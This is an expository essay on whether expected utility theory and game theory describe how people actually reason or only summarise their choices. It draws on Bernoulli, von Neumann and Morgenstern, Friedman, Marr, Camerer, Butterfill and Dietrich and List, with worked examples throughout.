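# Does decision theory describe how people reason? Choice models and the thinking behind choices

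## What does it mean to behave as if one maximised expected utility?

Decision theory is the formal study of choice between options whose results are uncertain. Under its standard model, expected utility theory, the value of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Eighteenth-century mathematicians worked out the first version of the theory, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944).

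The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) opens by describing the field as concerned with "the reasoning underlying an agent's choices". Many economists would not accept that description. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage defended a different interpretation in 1948, in which people choose *as if* they had calculated expected utilities, and an economist can use the theory without assuming that anyone does the calculation. "As if" has a fairly exact meaning here, which comes from a theorem.

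### Lotteries, preferences and utilities

A lottery, in the technical sense, is an option that yields stated outcomes with stated probabilities. A coin toss for $100 is a lottery that yields $100 with probability 0.5 and nothing with probability 0.5. A guaranteed $40 is also a lottery, because it yields $40 with probability 1. The term also applies to choices outside gambling. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma imagines someone who wonders whether to spend a year living on a boat. If the boat has a 50% chance of being seaworthy, moving aboard is a lottery between a year without storm damage and a year with it.

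A preference is a comparison between two options. Thoma gives two usual readings of the claim that a person prefers x to y. It can mean that she judges x to be at least as worth choosing as y, or that she tends to pick x when both are on offer. A person's judgements and choices can differ, and philosophers disagree over which reading to use. Preference in this "at least as good" sense is called weak preference. If it holds in both directions, the person is indifferent; if it holds in only one, her preference is strict.

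Utility is a number attached to an outcome, higher for better outcomes. The expected utility of a lottery L is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

In Thoma's example, a year on a sound boat has utility 200, a year on a leaky one 20, and staying at home 100. The boat is equally likely to be sound or leaky, so moving aboard has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110. This is more than the 100 from staying at home, so a person who maximises expected utility moves aboard.

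The arithmetic is easy once the numbers 200, 20 and 100 are given, but the two classic versions of the theory differ over where such numbers come from.

### Bernoulli's version: utilities first

In a 1654 letter to Pierre de Fermat, Blaise Pascal valued a gamble at its average payout in money. Nicolas Bernoulli later found a game for which this rule gives an implausible value. A coin is tossed until it lands heads. The player gets one ducat if that happens on the first throw, and the prize doubles with each additional throw needed. Each possible throw adds half a ducat to the average payout, so the average is infinite, yet any sensible person would gladly sell the chance to play for twenty ducats.

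His cousin Daniel Bernoulli (1954), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, first published in Latin in 1738, proposed averaging utility instead of money. He imagines a very poor man who holds a ticket with an equal chance of paying nothing or 20,000 ducats. The poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. The ticket is the same for both, so the difference must lie in what money is worth to each. Bernoulli assumed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what one already owns, which makes utility a logarithm of wealth. On his rule, the coin game is worth about three ducats to a man who owns ten and about six to a man who owns a thousand.

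The Geneva mathematician Gabriel Cramer had reached the same idea ten years earlier, in a letter that Bernoulli reprints at the end of his paper. Cramer tried a different curve, the square root, on which 40 million ducats give twice the satisfaction of 10 million. On this curve, the coin game is worth about 2.9 ducats.

Suppose Chooser A follows Cramer's rule exactly and is offered either $40 for sure or an 80% chance of $100 (and otherwise nothing). A calculates the utility of $40 as its square root, 6.32. A then calculates the utility of $100 as 10, multiplies it by 0.8 to get 8, and gambles because 8 is more than 6.32. A has these utilities before choosing, and the choice results from the calculation. If Bernoulli's version is read as psychology, people value each possible outcome, weight each value by its probability, add up the results for each option and choose the option with the highest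 total.

### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's version: preferences first

By the early twentieth century many economists doubted that utility was a quantity at all. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that this doubt threatened the whole theory, because if people can only rank outcomes as better or worse, there are no numbers to multiply by probabilities, and so no average to maximise. The philosopher Frank Ramsey showed in 1926, and von Neumann later rediscovered, that choices between risky options can measure how far apart outcomes are. Suppose a woman prefers $100 to $25 and $25 to nothing. That ranking does not show how far apart the three outcomes are for her. But if she is also indifferent between $25 for sure and a fair coin toss for $100 or nothing, then $25 lies exactly halfway between nothing and $100 on her utility scale.

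Von Neumann and Morgenstern accordingly start from preferences between lotteries and assume no utilities. Writing L ≽ M for "the chooser finds L at least as good as M", a common modern statement of their conditions has four axioms:

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. The chooser is never simply stuck.
2. Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
3. Continuity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, there is some probability p at which the chooser is indifferent between M and a gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
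4. Independence: L ≽ M if and only if a gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise is at least as good as the same gamble with M in place of L, for every lottery N and every p above zero.

Independence is the least obvious of these. Chooser A prefers an 80% chance of $100 to $40 for sure. Suppose a coin toss first decides whether A gets to choose, and A gets nothing if it lands tails. The options are now a 40% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $40. Independence requires A to still prefer the $100 gamble, because the coin toss worsens both options in the same way. A does still prefer it, because its expected utility is 4 and the other option's is 3.16.

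Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a chooser's preferences satisfy all the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). Such results are called representation theorems because they show that a formula can represent the preferences.

A's choices illustrate the idea behind the proof. The theorist assigns the worst outcome, $0, a utility of 0 and the best, $100, a utility of 1. The utility of any sum in between is the probability at which the chooser finds a chance of $100 exactly as good as that sum. Continuity guarantees that there is such a probability. A finds $25 as good as a 50% chance of $100, and $40 as good as a 63.2% chance, so their utilities are 0.5 and 0.632. If a lottery gives A an even chance of $25 or $40, independence permits the theorist to replace each sum with the gamble that A finds equally good. The result is a single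 chance of $100, equal to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.632, or 56.6%, which is also the lottery's expected utility. Every lottery over these outcomes can be reduced in this way to a chance of $100, and the chooser prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

The scale is arbitrary. As Thoma notes, the function is unique only up to positive linear transformations, which means that multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, changes no preference. A's choices therefore don't show that $100 is "twice as good" as $25, since a different zero point would give a different ratio. But comparisons of differences in utility stay the same under every change of scale. For A, the step from nothing to $25 is as large as the step from $25 to $100.

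A person who meets the axioms need only rank the lotteries in front of her and take the one she ranks highest. The utility function plays no part in her choice, since a theorist constructs it afterwards from the ranking. The formula is the same as Bernoulli's, and the HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* calls the two versions formally identical but different in interpretation. The difference matters because the two utility functions can diverge in the same person. Someone who hates suspense might enjoy $100 exactly four times as much as $25 and still be indifferent between $25 and a coin toss for $100. Her enjoyment rises in proportion to the money, but her von Neumann-Morgenstern utility for money is curved because it also reflects her attitude to risk.

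In 1954, Savage extended the method to cases in which the chooser is not given any probabilities. Under stronger assumptions, he derived both a utility function and a set of subjective probabilities (roughly, degrees of confidence) from preferences between acts. As before, the numbers exist if the preferences satisfy the assumptions.

"She behaves as if she maximised expected utility" can therefore have a precise meaning that is true of anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms, whatever goes on in her head. It is true of A, who does the calculations, and would be equally true of someone with the same preferences who did not know what a square root was.

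### The same choices by a different route

Chooser B follows a rule of thumb. When offered a choice between a sure sum and a chance at a prize, B takes the sure sum if it is at least a quarter of the prize and gambles otherwise. B ignores the probability of winning.

When the chance of the prize is 50%, A and B always make the same choice. A takes a sure sum s over a coin toss for a prize X when √s is at least half of √X, assuming A settles ties in favour of the sure sum. Squaring both sides gives s ≥ X/4, which is B's rule. An observer who saw only choices of this kind could not tell A and B apart, however many there were and whatever the prizes.

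At other probabilities they part company:

| Offer | A compares | A chooses | B chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30, or a 50% chance of $100 | 5.48 with 5 | $30 | $30 |
| $20, or a 50% chance of $100 | 4.47 with 5 | gamble | gamble |
| $40, or an 80% chance of $100 | 6.32 with 8 | gamble | $40 |
| $10, or a 20% chance of $100 | 3.16 with 2 | $10 | gamble |

A's threshold is $64 when the chance of $100 is 80% and $4 when the chance is 20%, while B's is $25 in both cases.

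No other utility function makes B an expected-utility maximiser either. We can set the utility of $0 at zero. B takes $25 over an 80% chance of $100, so u(25) is at least 0.8 × u(100). B prefers a coin toss for $104 to $25, because a quarter of $104 is $26, so u(104) is more than twice u(25), and therefore more than 1.6 × u(100). B also takes $26 over an 80% chance of $104, so u(26) is at least 0.8 × u(104), which is more than 1.28 × u(100). This means $26 would have to be worth more to B than $100. If B prefers more money to less, no way of filling in the rest of B's preferences satisfies all four axioms.

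So B behaves exactly as if maximising expected utility within one range of choices, but cannot be maximising it across all of them. An "as if" claim always applies to a particular range of choices, and the observed range is usually narrow. Experiments are needed to determine whether real people choose like A, B or neither.

### What people use the theory for

Whether the difference between A and B matters depends on what the theory is used for. Lara Buchak's *Decision Theory* separates a descriptive use, which belongs mostly to psychology, from normative and interpretive uses. Thoma divides the normative use into judging choices and guiding them.

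Economists usually aim to predict choices. An economist who had seen A and B face only coin tosses would write down the same square-root function for both and forecast that both will gamble on the 80% chance of $100. The forecast is right for A but wrong for B. If the economist only needs to forecast choices about coin tosses, B's thinking makes no difference.

A choice can also be judged rational even if the person didn't calculate. Thoma points out that one could consistently hold expected utility theory to be a good standard for judging actions but a bad method for choosing them, if people tend to make mistakes in the calculations and do better with simpler rules. The standard itself is also ambiguous. Buchak distinguishes two things that "maximise expected utility" could require. The first is that you maximise the expectation of the utility function you actually have. The second is only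 that there be *some* utility function whose expectation you maximise, and this weaker requirement is equivalent to obeying the axioms. On coin tosses alone, B meets the weaker requirement, since a square-root utility function fits B's choices. But suppose B's satisfaction from money is actually proportional to the amount. Then a coin toss for $100 is worth 50 to B, and by taking $30 instead, B fails the first requirement while meeting the second.

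Philosophers have also used the theory to infer what people believe and want from what they do. Ramsey used it to infer degrees of belief from behaviour. Donald Davidson argued that nobody can infer attitudes from actions without assuming that the attitudes fit together more or less rationally, and David Lewis took expected utility theory to describe this fit. According to Thoma, such inferences require that people's choices mostly reflect their preferences and that their preferences mostly obey the axioms. B's case shows how this can go wrong even when the observed choices look perfectly orderly. An interpreter who saw only the coin tosses would attribute to B a square-root valuation of money that B has never used.

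The oldest use of expected utility theory is to guide deliberation. Bernoulli wanted rules "whereby anyone could estimate his prospects", and he worked through the case of a Petersburg merchant with goods worth 10,000 rubles on a ship from Amsterdam. Five ships in a hundred are lost at that time of year, and insurance costs 800 rubles. By the logarithmic rule, the merchant should go uninsured only if he owns more than about 5,043 rubles besides the cargo. In this use somebody actually performs the calculation, so the effort it takes matters. Thoma observes that a real decision, described with every circumstance the person cares about, would be far too large for anyone to solve. People who want guidance have to work with a simplified problem and hope that it gives roughly the same answer.

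The equation is the same in each of these uses. In the lecture notes *Construals of Decision Theory*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill draws on Peter Godfrey-Smith's distinction between a model and a construal of it. A model is a structure, and a construal is a scientist's view of how that structure relates to the world. Butterfill gives the example of a model of a house, which may begin as a daydream, become a plan once there is money to build, and serve as a map after the house is finished, all without changing. Similarly, one scientist may treat a model as a device for turning inputs into predictions, while another treats it as a faithful map of the target's inner workings. Butterfill proposes that decision theory leaves the construal entirely open. If he is right, anyone who wants to read the theory as an account of reasoning needs an argument from outside the theory.

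### Marr's three levels

Terms from the study of vision help clarify what such an argument would have to establish. The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) held that a complete understanding of any information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

Marr's first level is what the device computes, and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the total stays the same if the goods are reordered or split into two piles and paid for separately, and a refund cancels a purchase. Marr notes that these conditions define addition uniquely. The second level is how the device computes it, meaning the notation and steps it uses. The register might use decimal numerals and add from the right, carrying whenever a column exceeds nine. The third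 level is the physical medium, which can differ even when the steps are the same, as when a child with a pencil follows the same steps as the register's circuits. Marr stressed that the levels constrain one another only loosely, so many procedures can perform the same computation, and many machines can carry out the same procedure.

Like the shoppers' conditions, the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms specify a pattern of choice but not the steps that produce it, though unlike the rules for a bill, they leave each chooser's utility function open. For example, A decides between a sure sum s and a probability p of a prize X by comparing √s with p√X. Someone else could compare s with p² × X, which involves no utilities. If both procedures are carried out without error, they give the same answer for every offer of a sure sum against a single prize, so no such offer can distinguish them. A and B are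 easier to tell apart, because B computes a different function that happens to match A's on coin tosses, and a few offers at 80% will reveal the difference.

We can still distinguish the two methods by their errors. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or given too little information. From such evidence, he and Tomaso Poggio concluded that the brain does not use their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes, and they replaced it without changing their account of what the brain computes. Suppose A can only calculate square roots to the nearest whole number. Offered $37 or a 60% chance of $100, A gets 6 for both options and sees a tie. The person who squares the probability compares 37 with 36 and prefers the $37. To learn which steps someone follows, a psychologist would look at errors like A's, or at how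 long each choice takes.

Describing a device at even the first of Marr's levels means claiming that it really computes a particular function and that there is a reason why it should. Butterfill counts a computational description of a psychological process as only one of five possible construals of decision theory. Others include a normative ideal and a way of identifying patterns in behaviour. An economist who holds that people behave as if they maximised expected utility may be claiming only that the formula fits their choices, which is less than Marr's first level requires.

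## Why leave the thinking process out of the theory?

Some economists and philosophers hold a more general view, called process-agnosticism, that a theory of choice makes no claim about the steps, conscious or not, by which a person gets from information to a choice. Benhabib and Bisin (2008), in *Choice and Process*, would like economists to study those steps, but they too describe traditional decision theory as "agnostic about the process underlying choice itself". People have come to process-agnosticism for different reasons. The oldest is that economists want a theory mainly for prediction.

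### Billiard players and ball-catchers

Friedman and Savage wanted to explain, among other things, why the same person might buy both insurance and lottery tickets, paying to avoid one risk and to take another. According to Starmer's *Friedman's Risky Methodology* (2004), they fitted both purchases with a single utility curve for wealth. On some stretches of the curve each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, and on others it adds more. They expected readers to object that people don't consult such a curve before buying a lottery ticket. They answered that an as-if hypothesis doesn't require anyone to, and that its sole test is whether it predicts the relevant decisions accurately enough, so it didn't matter whether psychologists could find any sign of the calculation.

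Critics still raise this objection. Thaler (2016), a founder of behavioural economics, takes the assumption that people choose optimally to imply that they have "infinite cognitive abilities". Friedman and Savage would have replied that this follows only if the model describes how people think.

Friedman and Savage's best-known illustration is an expert billiard player. We could probably predict his shots very well by supposing that he knows the equations for the paths of the balls, measures every angle by eye and does the sums instantly. Nobody thinks he does this, but we trust the predictions because a player who couldn't reach roughly the same results some other way would not be an expert. In his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman reused the example and extended it to firms. A firm that strays too far from the most profitable course loses money and eventually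 closes, so the survivors behave as if they were maximising returns, whether by calculation, habit or luck. He thought that asking businessmen how they set their prices was about as useful as asking octogenarians why they had lived so long.

Friedman was defending two claims, and the much safer one is that an unrealistic assumption does not refute a model. Under air pressure of about 15 pounds per square inch, a compact ball dropped from a roof falls almost exactly as it would in a vacuum, but a feather does not. Nobody could tell whether 15 pounds is "close enough to zero" without seeing how things fall.

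Friedman also held that knowing a model's assumptions are false doesn't help predict where the model will fail. His example was the hypothesis that leaves on a tree grow where they would if each one sought as much sunlight as possible. The hypothesis will hold for some trees and soils and fail for others, and Friedman expected that the leaves' inability to do mathematics would not help determine which. This may be true of leaves, but if people reach good results by a different method from the model's, knowing their method might help predict when the results will stop being good.

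Catching a fly ball is a convenient test because researchers have worked out a good deal about how people do it. An as-if model would have the fielder calculate the landing point from the ball's speed, direction and spin, and run there. Psychologists who study simple rules have instead proposed a process model called the gaze heuristic. Once the ball is high in the air, the fielder watches it, starts running, and adjusts speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. The fielder doesn't need to know where the ball will land. As the ball falls to eye level, its height above the eyes shrinks to zero, so the angle can stay at, say, 40 degrees only if the horizontal distance also shrinks to zero and the fielder meets the ball.

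While the ball is still rising, the angle can't stay constant, and a slightly different rule applies. The physicist Seville Chapman derived it in 1968. Suppose a fielder is already standing where the ball will land. If T is the total flight time, u the ball's horizontal speed and g the acceleration due to gravity, then after t seconds (leaving out air resistance) the ball is at height ½gt(T − t) and at a distance u(T − t). The tangent of the angle of gaze is the height divided by the distance:

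tan θ = ½gt(T − t) / u(T − t) = gt / 2u

The tangent therefore rises at a constant rate. If the ball is going to drop in front of the fielder, the rise slows down, and if it is going over his head, the rise speeds up. A fielder who keeps the rise steady by running forward in the first case and backward in the second will end up where the ball comes down.

Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball or Only How to Get There?*, filmed skilled fielders as they ran forward or back for balls from a bowling machine 45 metres away. The fielders ran at speeds that kept the tangent of their gaze angle rising steadily, and they did not usually run to the landing point and wait there. On ordinary flights, a fielder who predicts the landing point and one who follows a gaze rule both make the catch and run along similar paths. To distinguish the two methods,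 Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren (2009), in *Catching Fly Balls in Virtual Reality*, used virtual reality to alter the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. The players ran as the steady-tangent rule predicts, not as they would have if they had worked out a landing point from the earlier part of the flight. The results also counted against a competing visual rule, on which fielders run so that the ball appears to travel in a straight line.

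A forecaster using the as-if model would have done well as long as the balls flew normally. The economist in the earlier example was in the same position, having seen Chooser B face only coin tosses before having to forecast B's choices at 80%. In both cases, a correct account of the process would have given the right forecast under conditions nobody had yet observed.

The catching experiments do not refute Friedman's test by prediction, since the gaze rule won by that test. He preferred the biological account of the leaves, that sunlight makes them grow, because it belonged to a more general theory that had survived more chances to fail. But the experiments do undermine his confidence that an economist can work out the limits of a model without looking at the process. We can also learn little from them about how people choose insurance, lottery tickets or a pension, because those choices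 lack the continuous visual feedback that shows a fielder whether he is going wrong.

That difference also weakens the billiard analogy. We trust the player to choose good shots because he is an expert, and we trust firms to choose well because bad ones go bankrupt. No similar process removes people who buy the wrong insurance. Where such a process does exist, it selects for behaviour that worked in past conditions, and two fielders who catch ordinary balls equally well may act quite differently when a ball moves strangely.

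Benhabib and Bisin give a statistical argument for studying the decision process. Suppose that low prices and a rising income excite a shopper, with strength α, and that her excitement makes her buy, with strength γ. An economist who sees only prices, incomes and purchases can estimate the product αγ and describe her as if she had a perfectly stable preference. One who also measures her excitement, perhaps through her heart rate, can estimate each link separately and so estimate the product more precisely. This gain depends on having a model of how the links work. Without one, adding heart rate to the data would only reveal another correlation, like the one between hot weather and ice cream sales. Benhabib and Bisin acknowledged that little of this work had been done, and in 2008 they found it hard to name any data on decision processes that had fundamentally improved the understanding of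 choice.

Friedman also granted in the 1953 essay that what counts as a test depends on what one wants to know. His example was basing-point pricing, in which all the sellers in an industry calculate delivered prices as though their goods had come from the same place. To predict which industries will adopt the system, one can assume that firms seek monopoly power and see whether the predictions hold. To decide whom to prosecute for conspiracy, one can use letters and memoranda between the firms as direct evidence. Someone who wants to know how people reason is in the prosecutor's position, and an as-if model's success in predicting prices gives her only indirect evidence.

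### Do only choices count as evidence?

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, took a harder line than Friedman and Savage. They were answering behavioural economists and neuroeconomists, who wanted to bring psychological findings and brain measurements into economic models. Moscati (2021), in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, summarises their view as being that economists should describe and predict what people choose and leave the psychological causes alone. On this view, preferring x to y just means choosing x when both are available.

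Their main argument, which Schipper (2009) quotes at length in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, is a dilemma about new economic theories inspired by psychological evidence. If such a theory makes new predictions about behaviour, economists can test it against people's choices, and its origin no longer matters. If it makes no new predictions, the change was empty. Either way, economists never need the psychological evidence to judge the theory.

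Friedman and Savage had not followed such a strict rule. In a second paper, published in 1952, they argued that the axioms of expected utility theory are very appealing on reflection, and called this indirect evidence for the theory. The reader would see that he would not deliberately violate the axioms, and they took this as some reason to think that people generally avoid flagrant violations. Starmer objects that accepting a principle doesn't show that someone acts on it, unless people rarely act against principles they accept. A well-tested theory of how the mind turns principles into choices could support that assumption, but using one would mean giving up the as-if method that Friedman and Savage were defending.

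*The case for mindful economics*, by the economist Colin Camerer, is the most direct reply to Gul and Pesendorfer. Camerer separates two things in their paper. One is a definition of economics that covers only choices. He says there is no point in debating a definition, because it draws a boundary without supplying evidence that the boundary is a good one. The other is the claim that the ordinary language of preferences, beliefs and constraints is flexible enough to cover whatever psychologists find, which he thinks is worth debating.

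Camerer disagrees with Gul and Pesendorfer, for example, about American tourists in London who look left before stepping into the road and miss the car coming from the right. Gul and Pesendorfer say the strategy of crossing only when no car is coming is unavailable to the tourist because of a "subjective constraint". Camerer thinks this is an odd way to put it, since nothing stops the tourist from turning his head. Psychologists know this kind of mistake from the Stroop task, which dates from a 1935 experiment. People have to name the colour of the ink in which a different colour word is printed, and many start to read out the word. The well-practised response comes first, and overriding it takes effort. In experiments, people get better at such tasks with repetition and do worse when tired or distracted, so Camerer infers that tourists talking on the phone will make the mistake more often.

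The tourist example doesn't fully avoid the dilemma. Camerer's account makes new predictions about who will step in front of cars, so economists could test it against observed behaviour, as Gul and Pesendorfer require. But with only the idea of a subjective constraint, no one would have thought to look at phones or fatigue. Benhabib and Bisin make a related complaint, that an economist must add a separate constraint for each new mistake, whereas one model of attention might explain many of them.

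Camerer also used a numerical example to answer Gul and Pesendorfer, who had written that neuroeconomists could not point to a single case of a choice parameter observed through brain imaging. He cited a 2005 study that he, Ming Hsu and others had done on ambiguity aversion, the reluctance to bet when the probabilities are unknown. The team estimated each person's ambiguity aversion from choices for money and found that people with less of it showed less activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. They extrapolated from this relationship to a person with no activity there and predicted a value of 0.85 for the parameter. They then tested patients with damage to that region and estimated a value of 0.82 from their choices.

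This is an impressive match, but it is only one result, from a group of patients whom few economists have any reason to study. The final check was again a set of choices. Gul and Pesendorfer's rule leaves out the source of the 0.85 figure, which could not have come from earlier choices by those patients because none were available. Companies and regulators face a similar difficulty with a product unlike anything already on sale, because they have no past choices of it to consult. Camerer thinks it conceivable that brain data could improve such forecasts, but he does not show that they do.

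Process data have a second use when several theories fit the same choices. By Camerer's count, about a dozen theories explain the basic pattern of ambiguity aversion. Economists could work out what each one implies for things such as contracts and share prices, and test them all, but this would take years. In the meantime, he proposes taking a theory more seriously if it fits what we know about the brain. Gul and Pesendorfer can accept this as advice about where to look first, but their rule forbids treating it as a test. This distinction may matter little to an economist who must make a forecast now, since she has to rely on one of the theories before there are choices that could decide between them. Andrew Schotter, an economist whom Schipper quotes, goes further and argues that we can trust a theory to keep working in changed conditions only if people choose as it predicts and for the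 reasons it gives.

Schipper argues that standard economics already depends on information that no choice could reveal. He imagines a sealed box that selects x when offered x or y. By Gul and Pesendorfer's definitions, whatever is inside has maximised its welfare. We then learn that the box contains a machine. Schipper thinks most economists would withdraw the claim about welfare, so they must have assumed that a person was choosing. He makes the same point comically by rewriting the opening of a paper by Gul and Pesendorfer on temptation, replacing the person with a machine that prefers salad in the morning and craves a hamburger by lunchtime.

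Schipper shows that if the number of options is finite, no set of choices can reveal whether a person or a machine made them. Three options, for instance, yield only seven possible menus. Someone can list whatever a person would choose from each menu and build a machine that reads out those answers, so that its choices match the person's exactly.

Schipper adds a second, more technical result for readers who accept that some machines have welfare. No general procedure can decide, for every machine, whether its choices satisfy a given consistent set of axioms. For any computer program, one can build a machine that first runs the program and, only if it finishes, makes choices that satisfy the axioms. A procedure that classified every such machine correctly would also determine whether each program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs. The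 difficulty disappears if the machine must answer within a fixed time. But Schipper thinks that any principled choice of time limit would have to take the process into account, and the standard theory offers no such limit.

The simple list supports his case better than the theorem does. As he acknowledges, the theorem applies even to a procedure that can open the box and read the machine's program, so it gives no reason to prefer evidence about process to evidence from choices. An experimenter could also set a deadline and treat it as part of the offer. The list is harder to dismiss because it shows that economists rely on a fact they do not get from choices, namely that the chooser is a person. But that fact is about which things the theory covers, so Gul and Pesendorfer could accept it and still refuse to use brain scans to decide between two theories of how shoppers behave.

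### Microbes, lizards, firms and states

Prediction and evidence are economists' concerns. Butterfill's argument for process-agnosticism, in the lecture notes *Decision Theory Is Agnostic about Processes*, starts from the fact that people apply game theory to very different things. Game theory is the branch of decision theory in which the result of each player's choice depends on what the others choose.

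Butterfill's main example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms sell the same product. If both keep their prices high, each earns 10. If one undercuts the other, it earns 14 and its rival earns 2. If both cut prices, each earns 5. Each firm does better by cutting, whatever the other does, so both cut and earn 5 when they could have earned 10. Avinash Dixit and colleagues, whose textbook Butterfill draws on, find the same structure among suspects under arrest, countries negotiating over the environment, and male bower birds, which can either guard the bowers they build to attract females or wreck a neighbour's. They explain cutthroat competition by saying that the rivals are caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Butterfill observes that this explanation doesn't require the players to think like game theorists, or even to be able to think.

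His other examples extend the theory to organisms that don't reason about their choices. Biologists have applied game theory to the patterns that form in populations of microbes, and to the side-blotched lizard, whose males come in three types. Orange-throated males take over territory from blue-throated ones. Blue-throated males guard their mates well enough to keep out yellow-throated ones. Yellow-throated males look like females and slip past the orange-throated ones to mate. Each type beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors, so none can take over for good. Unlike children playing that game, the lizards don't try to outguess each other, since each male inherits his throat colour.

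Butterfill sets out the argument in four steps, which come to this:

1. People apply game theory to everything from microbial populations to relations between countries.
2. The explanations it gives are of the same type in every case.
3. The processes that produce the behaviour probably differ from case to case.
4. Therefore game theory is agnostic about processes.

The first step is documented, and the third is hard to doubt if one compares a microbe with a foreign ministry, so the argument depends mainly on the second. If game theory explained lizards in one way and children in another, the explanation for children might well include a claim about how they think, and the lizards would not be evidence against that claim.

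Butterfill raises this problem himself in *Construals of Decision Theory*, where he repeats the four steps and then remarks that the explanations differ significantly because the construals differ between the cases. He relies on Godfrey-Smith's distinction between a model and its construals, which are the commentaries scientists supply with it. On this distinction, any claims are in the commentary rather than in the model itself.

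Friedman had made a similar distinction in 1953, between an abstract model and the rules for applying it. His example was a chalk mark on a blackboard, which geometry alone can't tell us whether to treat as a line, a surface or a solid. We treat it as a line if it stands for a demand curve and as a surface if we are colouring in a map. A chalk manufacturer should treat it as a solid, because a line or a surface has no volume and so would use up no chalk.

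With this distinction, the second step can mean two things. It may mean that every application uses the same mathematical structure, as the lizards, children, firms and bower birds all do. The argument then works, but it shows only that the structure, a table of payoffs, doesn't specify how the players arrive at their moves. Or the step may mean that every application makes the same kind of claim about the world, which is false. The biologist's payoffs are numbers of offspring, and she explains the mix of throat colours by differences in breeding success over generations. An economist who explains a price war usually takes the payoffs to be profits that managers want and can foresee. The economist's explanation would be in doubt if the managers turned out to be indifferent to profit, whereas the biologist's doesn't depend on whether lizards care how many offspring they have.

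The argument from range shows that the model itself does not specify a thinking process, but people who use the model may still be making claims about one. Physicists use the same equation for a weight bobbing on a spring and for the current in certain electrical circuits, and the equation specifies neither springs nor wires. But an engineer who applies it to a car's suspension is making claims about springs, and those claims may be wrong.

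The philosopher Francesco Guala reaches much the same position about preference, in work that Moscati reviews. He treats a preference as a disposition to choose in a certain way in certain circumstances, given certain beliefs. What underlies the disposition depends on the chooser. In a committee, a jellyfish or a robot it isn't psychological, and in an individual human being it mostly is. For Guala, then, the fact that committees also have preferences is no objection to reading a person's preferences psychologically. (Franz Dietrich and Christian List argue more boldly that preferences are real mental states because our best theories of choice refer to them.)

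Butterfill also needs another step to get from his conclusion to his title, because his four steps concern game theory and the title concerns decision theory. The conclusion carries over only if decision theory has a comparable range or is the same sort of model. He goes on to propose the second. On the first, Savage remarked in 1954 that even animals might be said to make decisions under uncertainty all the time, although formal reasoning presumably plays no part in them. He thought it played little part in children's decisions either, and less than one might wish in those of adults.

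If the model can be interpreted in more than one way, a scientist is free to choose a demanding interpretation. Butterfill ends his notes with an example that he finds hard to reconcile with the argument from range. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson uses decision theory to characterise one particular process behind animals' actions, as distinct from habit. He is making a claim about process with the same formula that economists use to avoid making one. Whether his claim is true depends on how the animals behave in experiments that can separate this process from habit, and the lizards and the price wars have no bearing on it.

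## Are preferences and utilities states of mind or summaries of choices?

Dickinson's claim makes sense only if the utilities and probabilities in his formula stand for something inside the animal. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether they stand for anything inside a person. Mentalism is the view that they stand for real mental states, and behaviourism about preference is the view that they only summarise patterns of choice.

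Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, illustrate the dispute with Franz, who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino at Starbucks. An economist can represent him with a utility function that assigns coffee a high value and a probability function that makes him likely to find coffee at Starbucks and unlikely to find it at the office. A mentalist thinks these functions describe, at least roughly, what Franz wants and believes, while a behaviourist thinks they summarise what he does and would do.

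Mentalism doesn't imply that Franz calculates anything. Wanting coffee is a state, while multiplying utilities by probabilities is a process, so someone could hold that Franz's preferences are real and still be agnostic about how they lead him to choose the coffee shop.

### Preferences and electrons

Behaviourism once dominated psychology and linguistics as well, but it lost that dominance after Noam Chomsky criticised the psychologist B. F. Skinner in 1959. Chomsky argued that treating children as systems that only link stimuli to responses could not explain how they learn to speak. For instance, children hardly ever make certain grammatical mistakes that random trial and error would produce. Dietrich and List think economists should give up behaviourism, as linguists did.

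They begin by separating two claims that often go together under the name "revealed preference": that choices are the only evidence for an economic theory, and that choices are all an economic theory is about. Gul and Pesendorfer hold both, but an economist could accept the first and reject the second. Archaeologists, for example, rely almost entirely on pots and other remains as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived.

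Dietrich and List then argue for mentalism from three premises:

1. Our best theories of economic decision-making contain relations or functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs, and the theories could not be true without them.
2. In any normal science, we provisionally accept as real whatever our best theories could not be true without, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
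3. Economics is a normal science.

We should therefore provisionally accept preferences and beliefs as real, as physicists do electrons, although they see only the trails electrons leave in a cloud chamber. One objection is that the real thing behind a utility function might not be mental. Dietrich and List answer that a mental state is, at least in part, whatever plays a certain role for the agent. If something in Franz motivates him as a preference would, that is good evidence that it is a preference.

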